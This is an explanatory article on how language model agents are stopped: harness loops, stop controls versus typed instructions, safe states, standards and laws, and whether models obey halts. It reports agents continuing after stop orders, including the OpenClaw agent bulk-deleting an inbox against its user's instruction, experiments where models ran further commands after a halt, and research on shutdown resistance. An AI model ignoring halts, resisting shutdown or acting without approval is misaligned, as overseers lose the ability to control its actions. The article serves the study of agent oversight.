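# Stop instructions for language model agents: when a halt is final and what counts as acknowledging it

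## What happens inside an agent when someone tells it to stop?

A language model agent is a language model combined with a program that carries out actions. The model only writes text. The program, which engineers call the harness, sends the model requests, reads its replies, runs the commands or edits the files they specify, and sends back the results. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, two assistants for programmers, work this way, as do agents that click through web pages or handle email.

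People often stop these agents partway, perhaps because they worded the task badly or can see that the agent is about to delete something they need. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026), a preprint by the builder of a desktop harness, reports counts from about three weeks of one person's logs. The logs held 320 completed turns (a turn is roughly the work that follows one message) and 40 that the person had stopped. The counts cover only one user of one program and are lower bounds because deleted chats are missing, but they suggest that stopping is a routine part of using an agent.

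A person can tell an agent to stop by typing "stop", which the model has to read, or by pressing a button that the harness handles without the model. What happens next depends on which method they used and what the agent was doing at the time.

### One task from start to finish

Suppose a person asks an agent to tidy a Downloads folder by moving the invoices to their own folder and deleting the duplicates, then email the accountant to say where the invoices are.

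The harness first assembles a request containing standing instructions, a list of the tools the model may use, and the person's message. The model generates its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. This first reply is a tool call, which is a request in an agreed format for the harness to perform an action, in this case running a command that lists the files in the folder. The command has not run yet. The harness checks whether the command is allowed, asks the person for approval if its rules require it, runs the command, adds the list of files to the conversation, and sends the whole conversation back to the model.

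The second reply is a command that moves twelve invoices. The third contains six tool calls, one for each duplicate. The fourth calls the mail tool. The fifth is plain text, something like "Done, the invoices are in their own folder". Because it contains no tool call, the harness displays it and waits for the person to type again. This small job takes five requests to the model and nine tool calls. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in OpenAI's coding agent, where a single message from a person can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

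A turn is everything between the person's message and the harness handing control back. A run is the whole authorised piece of work, from its start to its recorded end, and can take several turns. Vendors use these terms differently. In its guide to the loop behind Claude Code, Anthropic calls each pass through the loop a turn, so it would count five turns in the folder job where Bolin would count one.

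The moved invoices, the deleted duplicates and the email are effects, or changes outside the agent. Whether an effect can still be stopped depends mainly on whether it has passed its commit point, the moment after which the tool can no longer withdraw it by itself. The email reaches its commit point when the mail server accepts the message. Before that, the mail tool could still have dropped the connection, and the accountant would have received nothing. Work that has started but not finished when a stop arrives is called "in flight".

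### The end of a reply and the end of the work

Every reply from the model has a label for why the text ended. The labels in Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* include "end_turn" for a reply the model completed, "max_tokens" for one that reached a length limit, and "tool_use" for one that calls a tool. In the folder job, the first four replies would have the label "tool_use". So the model stops four times before the job is finished, and each time the harness then acts.

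Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, uses one list of "stop reasons" for the model's normal finish, a pause for a tool, a cancellation from outside and an exhausted limit. The presence of a stop reason in a log therefore means very little, and is easy to misread, unless the reader checks which reason it is.

A turn normally ends when the model replies without calling a tool. In some harnesses, the model instead calls a finishing tool to signal that it is done. The harness can then check for unfinished background work before the model writes its closing message.

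Harnesses can also end a turn when it reaches a set limit. Anthropic's harness accepts a cap on the number of passes. With a cap of two, the folder job would end after the invoices had moved but before the first deletion, with an error record instead of a closing message. The harness also accepts a cap on spending, but it can check this only after a reply arrives, so the reply that exceeds the cap still completes. Joshi lists other endings, including a provider that keeps failing, a safety stop and the person pressing Stop, and argues that a harness must record which one occurred because otherwise "a turn that finished and a turn that died look the same."

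The end of a turn isn't necessarily the end of the run, either. Bolin points out that the closing message may be a question. If the agent had written "These six files look like duplicates, shall I delete them?", the turn would be over with half the work still to do. Joshi describes harnesses that move a slow command to the background, end the turn, and automatically start a new one when the command finishes. Between those turns, the agent would look idle to someone watching the screen. A run's state is terminal only if the run can take no further action.

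### Text for the model, or a command to the harness

A stop instruction is a text request to halt that works only if the model reads it and chooses to follow it. A stop control is a button, signal or program call that makes the harness halt the agent, without any decision by the model.

OpenAI's *Codex App Server* documents the interface that other programs use to control Codex. The interface has a separate call for each route. The "turn/steer" call adds a message from the person to the turn in progress. The documented example is a change of plan ("Actually focus on failing tests first"), and "stop" would be sent the same way. The "turn/interrupt" call requests cancellation and contains only the identifiers of the conversation and the turn, with no message. If it succeeds, the turn ends with the status "interrupted" rather than "completed" or "failed".

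A model can obey a stop instruction only after reading it, and it cannot read it until the harness sends the next request. According to Joshi, a harness can hold a new message for the next turn, add it at the next step of the current turn, or refuse it if the turn is already closing. Suppose the person types "stop" while the third reply, which contains the six deletions, is still arriving. A harness that adds messages at the next step will run the deletions first, and the model will read "stop" alongside their results. A harness that holds messages for the next turn will also send the email, and the model will read "stop" after it has reported that everything is done.

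In Codex, a typed "stop" that arrives after the turn has ended can make the model start generating again. Codex rejects a "turn/steer" call when no turn is active, so the person's program has to use "turn/start", which begins a new turn.

Once the model reads the instruction, it generates a reply as it would to any other message. If the reply is plain text, the turn ends. If it contains another tool call, the basic loop runs that call, because nothing in the loop treats the word "stop" differently. The instruction can also be lost later. When a conversation grows too long for the model, the harness replaces the older part with a summary, and Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early on may not survive this. A summary could, for example, omit "Stop deleting files" if the user typed it an hour ago.

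A stop control avoids all of this because the model doesn't have to read or decide anything. *Stop Means Stop* (2026), a study of the stop functions in agent frameworks (the software kits developers use to build harnesses), makes the same distinction. It separates the study of an agent's incentives to avoid interruption from the study of whether the framework mechanically halts effects. A good result on one would not guarantee a good result on the other.

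If the person continues the conversation, the model may still need to learn about the interruption, and its only source is the record that the harness sends. Joshi recommends that the harness write different notes for a command that never ran and one that did not finish. If the harness writes nothing, the model has to guess whether the duplicates still exist.

### Where the stop lands

How much a stop control can prevent depends on when it arrives. The folder job has five moments worth separating.

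A stop is easiest to handle while the model is generating. The harness discards the half-written reply and doesn't run the tool calls in it, except that many harnesses start read-only calls, such as opening a file, before the reply has finished. Joshi's rule allows only read-only calls to start early, so a stop during the third reply leaves all six duplicates in place.

A stop can arrive before a tool starts, while the harness is working through the deletions in the completed third reply. Claude Code, for example, runs state-changing tools one at a time. If the stop arrives after the second deletion, a harness that checks for a stop only once per step may carry out the other four, whereas one that checks before every tool call will not. If an approval request is open on the screen, the harness has to withdraw it, because otherwise a late click on "Allow" can run the step even after the stop.

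If the stop arrives while the command that moves the twelve invoices is running, the harness has to kill a separate process on the computer, along with any processes it started. If this succeeds, perhaps seven invoices are in the new folder and five are in the old one. It does not always succeed. When Joshi interrupted a 30-second command after four seconds, the harness immediately reported it as aborted, but the command ran to its end in all three trials. A stop during generation took effect immediately in the only trial.

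*After the commit point.* Once the mail server has accepted the message, neither kind of stop can recall it. The only remedy is a new action, such as a second email with a correction. A single reply can have many commit points. Each file deletion has its own, so a stop that works perfectly can still leave two duplicates deleted and four in place.

*While a helper works.* A helper is a second agent that the first one starts, perhaps to sort a large subfolder of photographs. It runs its own loop of requests and tool calls, so it can be in any of the four situations above when the person stops the first agent. Joshi's rule is that stopping the first agent must also stop the helper. One of the failures listed under that rule is a command that a helper started early and that keeps running after the stop.

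A model can also stop one helper without ending the whole run. *Multi-Agent Computer Use* (2026) describes a system in which a coordinating model can put a helper's identifier on a cancel list in its reply. The coordinating program then kills the helper's process, records a placeholder result marked as cancelled, and lets the tasks that were waiting for that helper go ahead.

### Why the model can be idle while the run goes on

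During the 30-second command in Joshi's test, the model was doing no work for the conversation, because it computes only when it receives a request. In its API guide, Anthropic describes the interface as stateless, which means the harness must send the full conversation history with every request. Codex also sends the full history, and Bolin writes that one reason is to keep its requests "fully stateless." OpenAI offers an option to store the earlier conversation on its servers so that the harness doesn't have to resend it, but even then the model computes only when a request comes in.

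Nobody can therefore tell the model to stop during a tool call, because the model isn't running then and can't read the message. The message has to wait until the tool returns and the harness makes another request, which is too late if the tool is what needs to be stopped.

"The model stopped" and "the run stopped" are therefore different claims that need different evidence. The model stops after every reply, so in the folder job it had stopped even while the invoices were moving and the email was on its way to the server. To establish that the run has stopped, one has to know that no tool or helper is still working and that the harness will not automatically make another request.

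That last condition is easy to overlook. In another of Joshi's tests, a relay placed in front of the model provider answered a request with an instruction to wait 60 seconds. The harness waited about a minute and then resent the request, as designed. During that minute, the model was not generating and no tool was running, but the run was still live. A stop that arrived then would have had only the scheduled retry to cancel.

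## What should "stop" mean, and when is a stopped state final?

The instruction "stop" is ambiguous even when it arrives in time. It could apply to the current command, the task it belongs to, or all of the agent's work, including a job scheduled for tonight. It could hold until the person's next message or until someone authorises a restart. The person may want the agent to do nothing more, or may welcome a final step to leave things safe or a short report.

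What people want from a stop depends on why they are stopping the agent. Someone who spots a typo in a search needs a narrow stop that lasts a few seconds. Someone who suspects that an intruder is steering the agent wants everything to stop until an investigation is over, and probably doesn't want the agent to tidy up first. The Codex call "turn/interrupt" carries no message, so people can't use it to specify which kind of stop they want.

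### One stop under three readings

Suppose a company asks an agent to move 10,000 scanned contracts from an old database to a new one. The agent first locks the contracts so that staff can read but not edit them during the move. It then works through ten batches of 1,000, copying the files in each batch, comparing the copies with the originals, and then deleting the originals. An administrator stops the agent just after it copies the sixth batch. At that moment, 5,000 contracts are only in the new database, 1,000 are in both, and 4,000 are only in the old one.

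On a narrow reading, the administrator wants to halt only the current action, so the agent drops the sixth batch and carries on with the seventh. That would be right if the administrator had noticed one damaged batch, but if the new database is corrupting files, the agent would go on deleting good originals.

On a middle reading, the administrator wants to end the task but allows the agent to take a step to a safe state and report. The right step is hard to choose. The agent could complete the batch by deleting the 1,000 originals, or undo it by deleting the 1,000 copies. If the copies are faulty, completing the batch destroys the only good version. Neither deletion is urgent, since locked duplicates do little except take up space. Restoring edit access matters more, so the agent might unlock the 9,000 contracts that exist in only one place, keep the duplicates locked so that the two versions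 can't diverge, and report which contracts are duplicated.

On the strictest reading, the agent halts all work until someone authorises a restart, and it doesn't clean up or write a report. This is the easiest version to check, but it leaves all 10,000 contracts locked. If the administrator has gone home, staff will arrive the next morning unable to edit any of them, and will have to go through the logs to find out which database holds which contract.

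A safe state is one in which halting leaves no new hazard, such as a half-finished change. An immediate halt therefore isn't automatically safe, because the lock became a problem only when the agent stopped before removing it. Even on a much simpler machine like an escalator, an unwarranted press of the stop button can injure the riders, as Perez (2026) points out in *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how societies halt running systems.

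The agent can't work out the safe state from the word "stop" alone, so someone has to choose it before the job starts. In this case the best choice would be a lock that expires after an hour. Then even the strictest stop would be reasonably safe, and the agent would not need permission for a last step.

### How existing rules define a stop

The standard IEC 60204-1, which covers the electrical equipment of machines, divides stops into three categories, summarised in Universal Robots' *Stop Categories*. A category 0 stop removes power immediately. A category 1 stop brings the robot to rest in a controlled way and then removes power. A category 2 stop brings it to rest and leaves the power on. Schneider Electric describes category 0 as an "uncontrolled" stop, which means only that the machine has no power while it comes to rest. wenglor's *Stop Category* adds that categories 0 and 1 are suitable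 for shutting down when there is danger, whereas category 2 is only for changing the operating mode.

The categories carry over to agents fairly well. Killing the agent's processes and revoking its passwords in the middle of a command resembles category 0. Letting it reach a safe state and then revoking its access resembles category 1. An agent that halts but keeps its passwords, open connections and conversation, ready for the next message, is in something like category 2. An ordinary Stop button often produces this last kind of stop, which machine builders rule out for emergencies. The analogy is imperfect because cutting the power to a motor acts where the harm would occur, whereas a database server that has already received a command may still complete it after the harness is killed.

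Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, proposes a definition of "stop" specifically for language model agents. The proposal, the Recuse Signal, is a standard format for a server to ask an agent to withdraw. Its "halt" directive is for agents already at work. The server adds a line in a fixed format, followed by a notice in ordinary English, to something the agent is about to read, such as the output of its next command.

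The specification uses the internet standards convention in which MUST marks an absolute requirement and SHOULD marks one that allows exceptions for good reasons. An agent that receives a halt:

- MUST cease the current governed operation, with no further commands, queries, tool calls or sub-tasks;
- MUST NOT treat the unfinished task as a reason to continue;
- SHOULD stop gracefully, completing only the minimal step that leaves a safe state, and then give the reason, the identifier of the halt and a short account of what it did;
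- SHOULD treat the halt as authoritative even when its own prompt or plan implies that it should keep going.

These clauses conflict when reaching the safe state requires another command. In the contracts example, the opening MUST forbids the command to unlock the 9,000 files, but the third clause recommends it. Munirathinam's summary of the specification contains no rule for resolving this conflict. The notice that the agent reads is stricter than the clauses. It calls for no further commands, a report and the return of control to the operator, and doesn't mention a safe state.

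Munirathinam counts an agent as stopped only if it issues no command after the halt. That measure suits the experiments' task, a read-only check of a server's health, which leaves nothing to clean up. But if applied to the contracts, it would count a careful unlocking as a failure to stop.

The format has optional fields for scope and expiry, which could settle how much should stop and for how long, but Munirathinam's example of a halt uses neither. It does include a reason, chosen from a list that includes an operator's request, a change freeze, an exceeded budget and a suspected compromise. These reasons call for different kinds of stop, but the four clauses are the same for all of them. A change freeze has an end date, and it makes sense to let the agent tidy up first. If the operator suspects that someone has taken over the agent, the operator no longer trusts it to take even a "minimal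 step".

When one agent delegates work to another, both need the same definition of "stop". The Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol, which Google published in April 2025, is an open standard for such delegation. According to *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), version 1.0 was fixed in March 2026, and the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation that August. A2A divides work into tasks, each with an identifier and a state, and a stop applies to one task at a time. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* describes cancellation as an attempt that may fail, because the task may already have finished or may be at a stage that does not support cancellation.

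Legislators have mostly written about whole systems. Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or similar procedure that lets them "come to a halt in a safe state". The safe state is therefore part of the stop itself, much as in category 1. Perez objects that provisions like this one rarely specify what counts as a safe state, who may stop the system or when they may do so. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", that an amending law had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

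California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed on 29 September 2024, would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", meaning an end to the training of a covered model (one large enough for the bill to apply) and to the operation of all covered models and derivatives under the developer's control. It did not include copies that other people ran from published weights. This definition has the widest scope of those discussed here, but it covers only models. A full shutdown would prevent the contracts agent from receiving another reply, but it would not remove the lock or recall a command that the database had already accepted. A later California bill, SB 53, is narrower and relies on transparency, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

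| Definition | What has to stop | What may happen before the halt is complete | What allows work to resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recuse Signal, "halt" (a proposal) | The current governed operation | A minimal step to a safe state, then a short report | Control returns to the operator; no rule for restarting |
| A2A 1.0, "canceled" | One task | Not defined | Nothing restarts the task; follow-up work is a new task |
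| IEC 60204-1, category 0 | Power, immediately | Nothing under power | Not part of the category |
| IEC 60204-1, category 1 | Movement, then power | A controlled stop under power | Not part of the category |
| IEC 60204-1, category 2 | Movement only | A controlled stop under power | Not part of the category; power stays on |
| EU AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | The high-risk system | Whatever brings it to a safe state, which the provision leaves undefined | Not specified |
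| California SB 1047, "full shutdown" (vetoed) | Training, and all covered models and derivatives that the developer controls | Not part of the definition | Not part of the definition |

The last column has the fewest entries, and the gap extends beyond these few texts. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements about stopping, and none fully specified when operation may resume.

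### When "stopped" is a terminal state

A run that someone stops passes through four states, unless it ends by itself first.

```
running --> stop requested --> stopping --> stopped
                  |
                  +--> completed or failed
```

"Stop requested" means the harness hasn't yet acted on the request, so the run can still finish or fail normally. "Stopping" begins when the harness accepts the stop. From then on, no ordinary work may start, but a command may still be running, and any step needed to reach a safe state should happen during this period. The run is "stopped" when all of this activity has ended. If a command can't be killed, the run may remain in "stopping" for a long time, and the screen should show that.

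A state is terminal if the software allows no transition from it to a different state. If there is any route from "stopped" back to "running", even one the software rarely takes, then "stopped" isn't terminal.

Such routes are easy to leave in by accident. Joshi lists a case, labeled as believed rather than tested, in which the marker for resuming after a crash survives a deliberate stop, so a restarted harness continues the stopped work. An old approval request that still works is another route, and a message the person typed before pressing Stop may be one too. Joshi's rule is that each queued message must reach the model exactly once, even if the harness restarts in between. Unless the stop also clears or holds the queue, a forgotten "and then do the next batch" could start the work again.

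Under Joshi's rule, once the harness accepts a stop, no tool starts and the harness sends the model nothing more. The rule governs what may happen during "stopping", but following it doesn't mean the run has reached "stopped", because a tool that started earlier may still be running, as the 30-second command was in Joshi's test. The rule also prohibits the last step that the Recuse Signal recommends, at least when that step needs a new tool call. A harness that follows the rule therefore has to do any clean-up itself or rely on mechanisms such as locks that expire.

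A2A has nine task states. By Ghumare's count, four are terminal (completed, failed, canceled and rejected), two are active, two are "interrupted", and one is a placeholder for an unknown state. None of them means "stopping", so a client that has requested cancellation can't tell from the task's state that the cancellation is in progress. Sending a message to a terminal task produces an error, and so does trying to cancel it, so a developer can test this finality from outside by trying both.

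The developer can't test in this way whether the work behind the task has ended. Ghumare explains that A2A treats the agent at the other end as opaque, so the client sees the task's states but not the agent's tools, memory or plan. The contracts task could be labeled "canceled" while a copy command was still running.

A task in either of the two interrupted states, "input required" and "authentication required", is still open, and a person's reply continues it. These states are easily mistaken for a stop because nothing visible happens until the person replies. Suppose the agent answers "stop" with "Should I carry on with the seventh batch?" and the software records this as "input required". If the administrator replies, "Not now. Which files have moved?", that message goes into the open task. To make the stop final, the software has to record "canceled" regardless of what the model wrote.

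### Why a run can be final and a conversation can't

If a person adds a message to an old conversation and the harness sends it, the model will respond, even if only to say "I have stopped". No text in the conversation can prevent that, so a conversation has no terminal state of its own. A harness can lock a conversation, and Joshi describes harnesses that refuse new messages after a crash until the person has dealt with the lost turn. But anyone can still paste the same text into a new conversation.

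A2A similarly gives states to tasks but not to a "context", the identifier that groups related tasks and messages. According to the protocol's guide, *Life of a Task*, a task can't restart once it reaches a terminal state. A follow-up becomes a new task in the same context and can refer to the old task by its identifier.

However, a new run may resume the old work. After the stop, the administrator asks how far the agent got. The harness sends the model the whole conversation, including the original request to move 10,000 contracts, and the model replies with a command that copies the seventh batch. The old run is still marked "stopped", but the files are moving again under a new run with a new identifier. This can result from the way the software normally works. For example, the sample client that Ghumare describes clears the identifier of a finished task so that the next message starts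 a new one.

The objection is correct if finality is only a matter of record-keeping. *Life of a Task* gives three benefits of the rule against restarting: reliable references to past tasks, clear units of work and simpler development. Under the rule, a late result from the old task can't restart it, and the log shows which message led to the new activity, but none of this protects the remaining contracts.

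The objection is much weaker if permission ends with the run, so that a new run needs its own authorisation. A person who asks "How far did you get?" authorises the agent to read a log and answer, but not to copy anything, and the original request no longer authorises copying after the stop. A harness could enforce this by giving the agent read-only tools until the person explicitly restarts the move. This would require an extra click in the many cases where the person stopped the agent only to correct it, which is a good reason to let them choose how long a stop lasts when they issue it.

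Tying permission to the run also prevents a harness from bypassing a stop by relabelling the work. If a person stops the work while a background command is running, and the harness automatically starts a new turn when the command finishes, that turn is a transition out of "stopped" without fresh authorisation, whatever identifier the harness gives it.

In a chat, the person who pressed Stop can usually authorise a restart. A Recuse halt comes from the server, so a message from the agent's user shouldn't be enough to lift it. The restart may also depend on evidence. Perez describes how the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored access in stages, ending on 1 July, after training a classifier that blocked the demonstrated way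 around the models' safeguards. That stop concerned access to models rather than one agent's run, but its length depended on fixing a stated problem. Perez remarks that current provisions on stopping AI almost entirely neglect reopenings of this kind.

### What an agent may write after a stop

The definitions differ on whether the model should produce any text after a stop. The Recuse Signal calls for a report from the model. Joshi's rule excludes one because the harness sends the model no further requests, so the model cannot reply.

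A rule of silence after a stop is easy to check, because any later output from the model is a breach and nobody has to judge whether it was permitted. Silence also rules out a reply that starts as a report and ends with a tool call. The report might also be wrong. If the harness killed the copy command halfway, the record may not show how many files arrived, but the model could still write a plausible account of what happened.

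But the administrator does need to know that 1,000 contracts are in both databases and that the lock is still on. Otherwise the next person may repeat the sixth batch, or lose time working out why nobody can edit anything. If the agent reports nothing, the administrator also can't tell whether it stopped or crashed. According to Munirathinam, the identifier attached to each halt also gives the operator a record of which agent was asked to stop and when.

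The harness can provide much of this information without another request to the model. For the contracts, it could display "Stopped by the administrator at 14:02. Batch 6: copied. Deletion of originals: did not run." Besides the notes on unfinished commands, Joshi's rules call for a log entry before any tool with side effects starts, which supplies most of the information needed. The harness's records would not necessarily show that the lock prevents staff from working, because they list commands rather than their purpose. The administrator can ask the model about that afterwards, in a new run that permits only an answer. This seems better than either complete silence or a report that relies on the model alone.

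A report should also keep to what has happened and how things stand. If an agent plans, predicts or offers further work after a stop, that text is a projection. For example, "4,000 contracts are still only in the old database" is a report, while "Four batches remain, and I'll continue with the seventh" is a projection based on the same count. "Shall I continue?" is also a projection, because it offers further work. A warning that staff can't edit the contracts until someone lifts the lock belongs in the report, even though it looks ahead, because it describes a consequence of stopping.

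An offer to continue becomes a problem when software or another agent reads it and acts on it, because writing the offer is then itself an action. If only a person reads it, the offer is at worst a nuisance, and it can save time when the person does want to continue.

Weaker models sometimes announce work without making the tool call. Joshi describes harnesses that parse the model's replies for this and prompt the model again, up to three times. Suppose the administrator types "stop" instead of pressing the button, and the model replies, "Understood. I'll continue with the seventh batch later." The reply announces work and contains no tool call, so it matches the pattern the harness's guard is meant to catch, and the harness may prompt the model to go ahead. Joshi notes that such guards rely on word lists that miss other languages, so the same reply might restart the work in English but not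 in Danish.

Text can also have a delayed effect if the harness stores it as a plan. Joshi's rule for long conversations is that the next request must still include the open tasks after the harness replaces older messages with a summary. In normal use, this keeps the agent from forgetting what it was doing. After a stop, however, four batches still marked as open can return to the model as outstanding work, long after the administrator told the agent to stop. The harness therefore has to mark them as cancelled when it accepts the stop.

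When a helper stops, its final message may go to the agent that started it. "Batches seven to ten remain" is harmless to a person, but a coordinating agent may treat it as a reason to start another helper. Joshi's rule is that text from other agents should reach a model marked as data rather than as instructions, and Joshi's own harness failed that item on its checklist. Marking the text would not be enough, because a coordinating agent can reasonably act on data about unfinished work. The coordinating agent also needs to know that someone has stopped that work, and whether the stop covers the helper alone or the whole move.

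## Do language models stop when told to in words?

A typed "stop" can fail because the harness doesn't deliver it while the model is working, or because the model reads it and continues anyway. Someone watching the screen usually can't tell which happened, since the agent keeps running commands either way. Experiments can distinguish the two causes because the researcher controls when the text reaches the model.

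### When a typed message reaches the model

A typed "stop" can arrive too late, whether the harness holds it for the next turn or adds it at the next step. If the harness rejects the message, the person has to notice and send it again.

Joshi also lists ways a message can get lost, such as by arriving just as the turn closes or while the harness is summarising an overlong conversation. Some harnesses keep the queue of waiting messages only in memory, so a restart empties it. A "stop" in that queue would disappear, even if the harness recovered the interrupted work from its log.

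OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people often direct through messaging apps such as WhatsApp. According to OpenClaw's *Steering queue*, the agent by default tries to add a new message to the turn in progress. Suppose the model has asked for six file deletions in one reply, and the person types "stop" while the first is running. If OpenClaw runs the deletions one after another, it finishes the first, skips the other five, tells the model that they did not run, and then passes on the message. If it runs them in parallel, all six go ahead. The first deletion would run even if the person had typed "stop" a moment before it began, because OpenClaw doesn't check for new messages before starting the first call in a reply.

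The model reads "stop" only then, and its next reply may contain another tool call. OpenClaw's documentation warns that a typed request to stop work "does not confirm that the active turn stopped". To end work in progress, it recommends a separate command, "/stop", which the harness carries out itself.

OpenClaw's *Command queue* describes three other settings. Under "followup" and "collect", new messages wait until the run is over. Under "interrupt", any new message aborts the run, so even "thanks" would stop it. In a shared chat, the operator can also prevent participants from steering each other's runs. If a colleague then sees the agent deleting the wrong files and types "stop", the message is, by default, only queued for later. OpenClaw can also display a message before the running agent has taken it in, so the sender can't treat its appearance in the chat as acknowledgment.

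A program can hold back a typed stop request, leaving the model no opportunity to obey or disobey it. *Unable to cancel/interrupt ongoing agent execution*, a post by Ihza_Fikri_Zaki_Karu on Google's developer forum, describes typing "please stop previous process" in Antigravity, Google's programming tool, while the agent was running a command. The program held the message back with the notice "Executor has not processed the previous input yet", and the user could find no working Stop button. A reply advised closing and restarting the application, or waiting for a 30-second timeout if the agent was still stuck. This is one user's report about one installation.

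### The inbox that OpenClaw kept deleting

The best-known case of an agent carrying on after typed orders to stop is hard to interpret because it is unclear whether the orders reached the agent. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked OpenClaw to go through her email inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She told it not to act until she said so, but it began deleting emails in bulk.

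Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's post about the incident and describes her screenshot of the chat. At 6:00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing. She then wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands, one of them with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue wrote that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini hosting it, where she killed the processes.

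According to Yue, the inbox was so large that the harness replaced the older part of the conversation with a summary, which left out her instruction to wait. The same instruction had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Its loss explains why the deletions started, but not why three later messages had no effect.

Yue's account doesn't show whether those messages reached the model during the turn. The requests that the harness sent to the model after 6:00 would settle the question. OpenClaw's current default would have added her messages to the running turn, but an undated, unofficial guide, *streaming and queue mode*, describes a default that held every message until the turn ended. If her copy worked that way, the model was deleting emails without having seen any of her messages. The commands continued after both her question and her orders, which fits that explanation, but a model that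 read the messages and ignored them could have produced the same screen.

The agent's apology doesn't show whether it registered the three orders to stop. According to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, Yue asked whether the agent remembered being told not to act without approval, and it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." That reply is about the original rule and doesn't mention the orders to stop. Yue's question had also just restated the rule, so the model could have written the reply even if nothing else in the conversation still mentioned it.

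Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that commenters told Yue a plain "stop" is hard-coded into OpenClaw. In the screenshot, she never sent that word alone. The notes for version 2026.2.24 (OpenClaw, 2026) list an expanded set of stop phrases, including "stop openclaw" and "do not do that", two of the three orders Yue had typed. OpenClaw now also accepts stop phrases with trailing exclamation marks.

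A typed phrase that the harness recognises in this way is a stop control, although it looks like an instruction to the model. The phrase has to match exactly and be the whole message, so "Stop don't do anything" would probably still go to the model as an ordinary message. A person in a hurry is unlikely to know which phrases the harness recognises and which go to the model.

### Halts in the middle of a server check

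Munirathinam's experiments leave no doubt that the model received the stop instruction. They use the Recuse Signal, the proposed standard format for asking an agent to withdraw. The model's only tool ran commands on a remote server over SSH, the usual way of logging in to another computer. The model was asked to check the server's disk space, memory, load and busiest processes, and write a summary. It chose its own commands, typically four, and could only read information.

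After the first or second command, the experimenter delivered a halt, giving an operator's request as the reason. In one condition, the halt text followed the command's output, where a real server could put it. In the other, the same text arrived as a separate message in the conversation. Control runs had no halt. Munirathinam tested two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, with five trials for each combination of model, timing and condition. A later experiment repeated the command-output condition on GPT-4o-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the halt only after the second command.

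| Experiment and model | Where the halt appeared | Stopped | Mentioned the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | Command output | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| First: GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | Separate message | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Rerun: GPT-4o-mini | Command output | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Rerun: Gemini 2.5 Flash | Command output | 16 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

"Stopped" means that the model issued no commands after the halt. The OpenAI models in the first experiment issued about 2.5 more commands on average, roughly the rest of the health check. When the halt came in a separate message instead of in the command output, they still ran the remaining commands and wrote the summary. The only change was that they then noted that someone had asked them to stop, sometimes with an apology.

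Gemini's result shows that the experiment could produce a stop. All ten of its control runs completed the check, so the 16 runs that ended after the second command had not just finished early. But in at least three runs, Gemini mentioned the halt and carried on. Munirathinam did not test Gemini with the halt in a separate message.

Another experiment gave a simulated task to six models: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the decision was left to the model, it stopped in 28 of 120 trials. Gemini stopped in all 20 of its trials, while the other five models together stopped in 8 of 100, and none of them in more than 5 of 20. The overall rate of 23 percent is therefore a poor guide to how most of the models behaved. In the runs where the model didn't stop, it took about two more actions on average.

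These are small experiments by one author, who also wrote the proposed standard. Even zero stops in 40 trials is compatible with a true stop rate of up to about 9 percent, based on a 95 percent confidence interval. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini date from 2024, and models differ so much that these results are a poor guide to how a newer one would behave.

The task was also short and harmless. Running two more read-only commands made almost no difference to the operator, and the trials can't show whether a model that runs them would also finish deleting a folder. Munirathinam acknowledges that in some runs the model may have been winding down its work rather than ignoring the halt. Both count as failures under the specification.

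The number of commands run after a halt can also depend on the harness. If a model issues four commands in one reply and the halt follows the first result, the other three may run before the model receives the halt. Munirathinam mentions such batched calls in the six-model experiment. A count of commands run after the halt could therefore include some that the model had no chance to withhold.

### Why the models carried on

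Munirathinam thinks models continue after a halt mainly because of pressure to finish. The best evidence for this comes from the trials with a separate message, in which the models' own summaries show that they had the halt text and completed the check anyway. Research on shutdown resistance has found that some models act to prevent being turned off in controlled tests. Perez concludes from this that an instruction is only one more consideration for the model to weigh.

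Munirathinam also tested the Recuse Signal at login, before the agent had done any work. The task was to report how much disk space was free, and the login notice prohibited automated access. GPT-4o-mini withdrew in all 20 trials, although it had never stopped in the middle of the health check. GPT-4o withdrew in 15. These results are consistent with a model being more willing to abandon a task it has hardly begun.

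Gemini doesn't fit the pattern. It withdrew in 11 of 20 trials at login and stopped in 16 of 20 during the health check. The difference could be chance, but there is no sign that having started the work made Gemini less likely to stop. The two tests also differ in their wording and stated reasons, not only in how much work was already done.

*DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a set of 97 multi-stage analytical tasks, includes a test of whether pressure to finish fully explains why models don't stop when they should. If it does, telling a model that stopping counts as success should largely solve the problem. At some points in the tasks, a prerequisite has failed and the agent should stop, while at others it should continue. Under the revised instructions, a justified stop counted as completing the task, and continuing without justification earned no credit.

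With this permission, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stopped at 79 percent of the points where it should have, up from 23 percent. However, it continued at 67 percent of the points where it should have, down from 82 percent. DeepSeek V4 Pro's stopping rate remained at 23 percent, and 12 of the 13 agents stayed below 50 percent.

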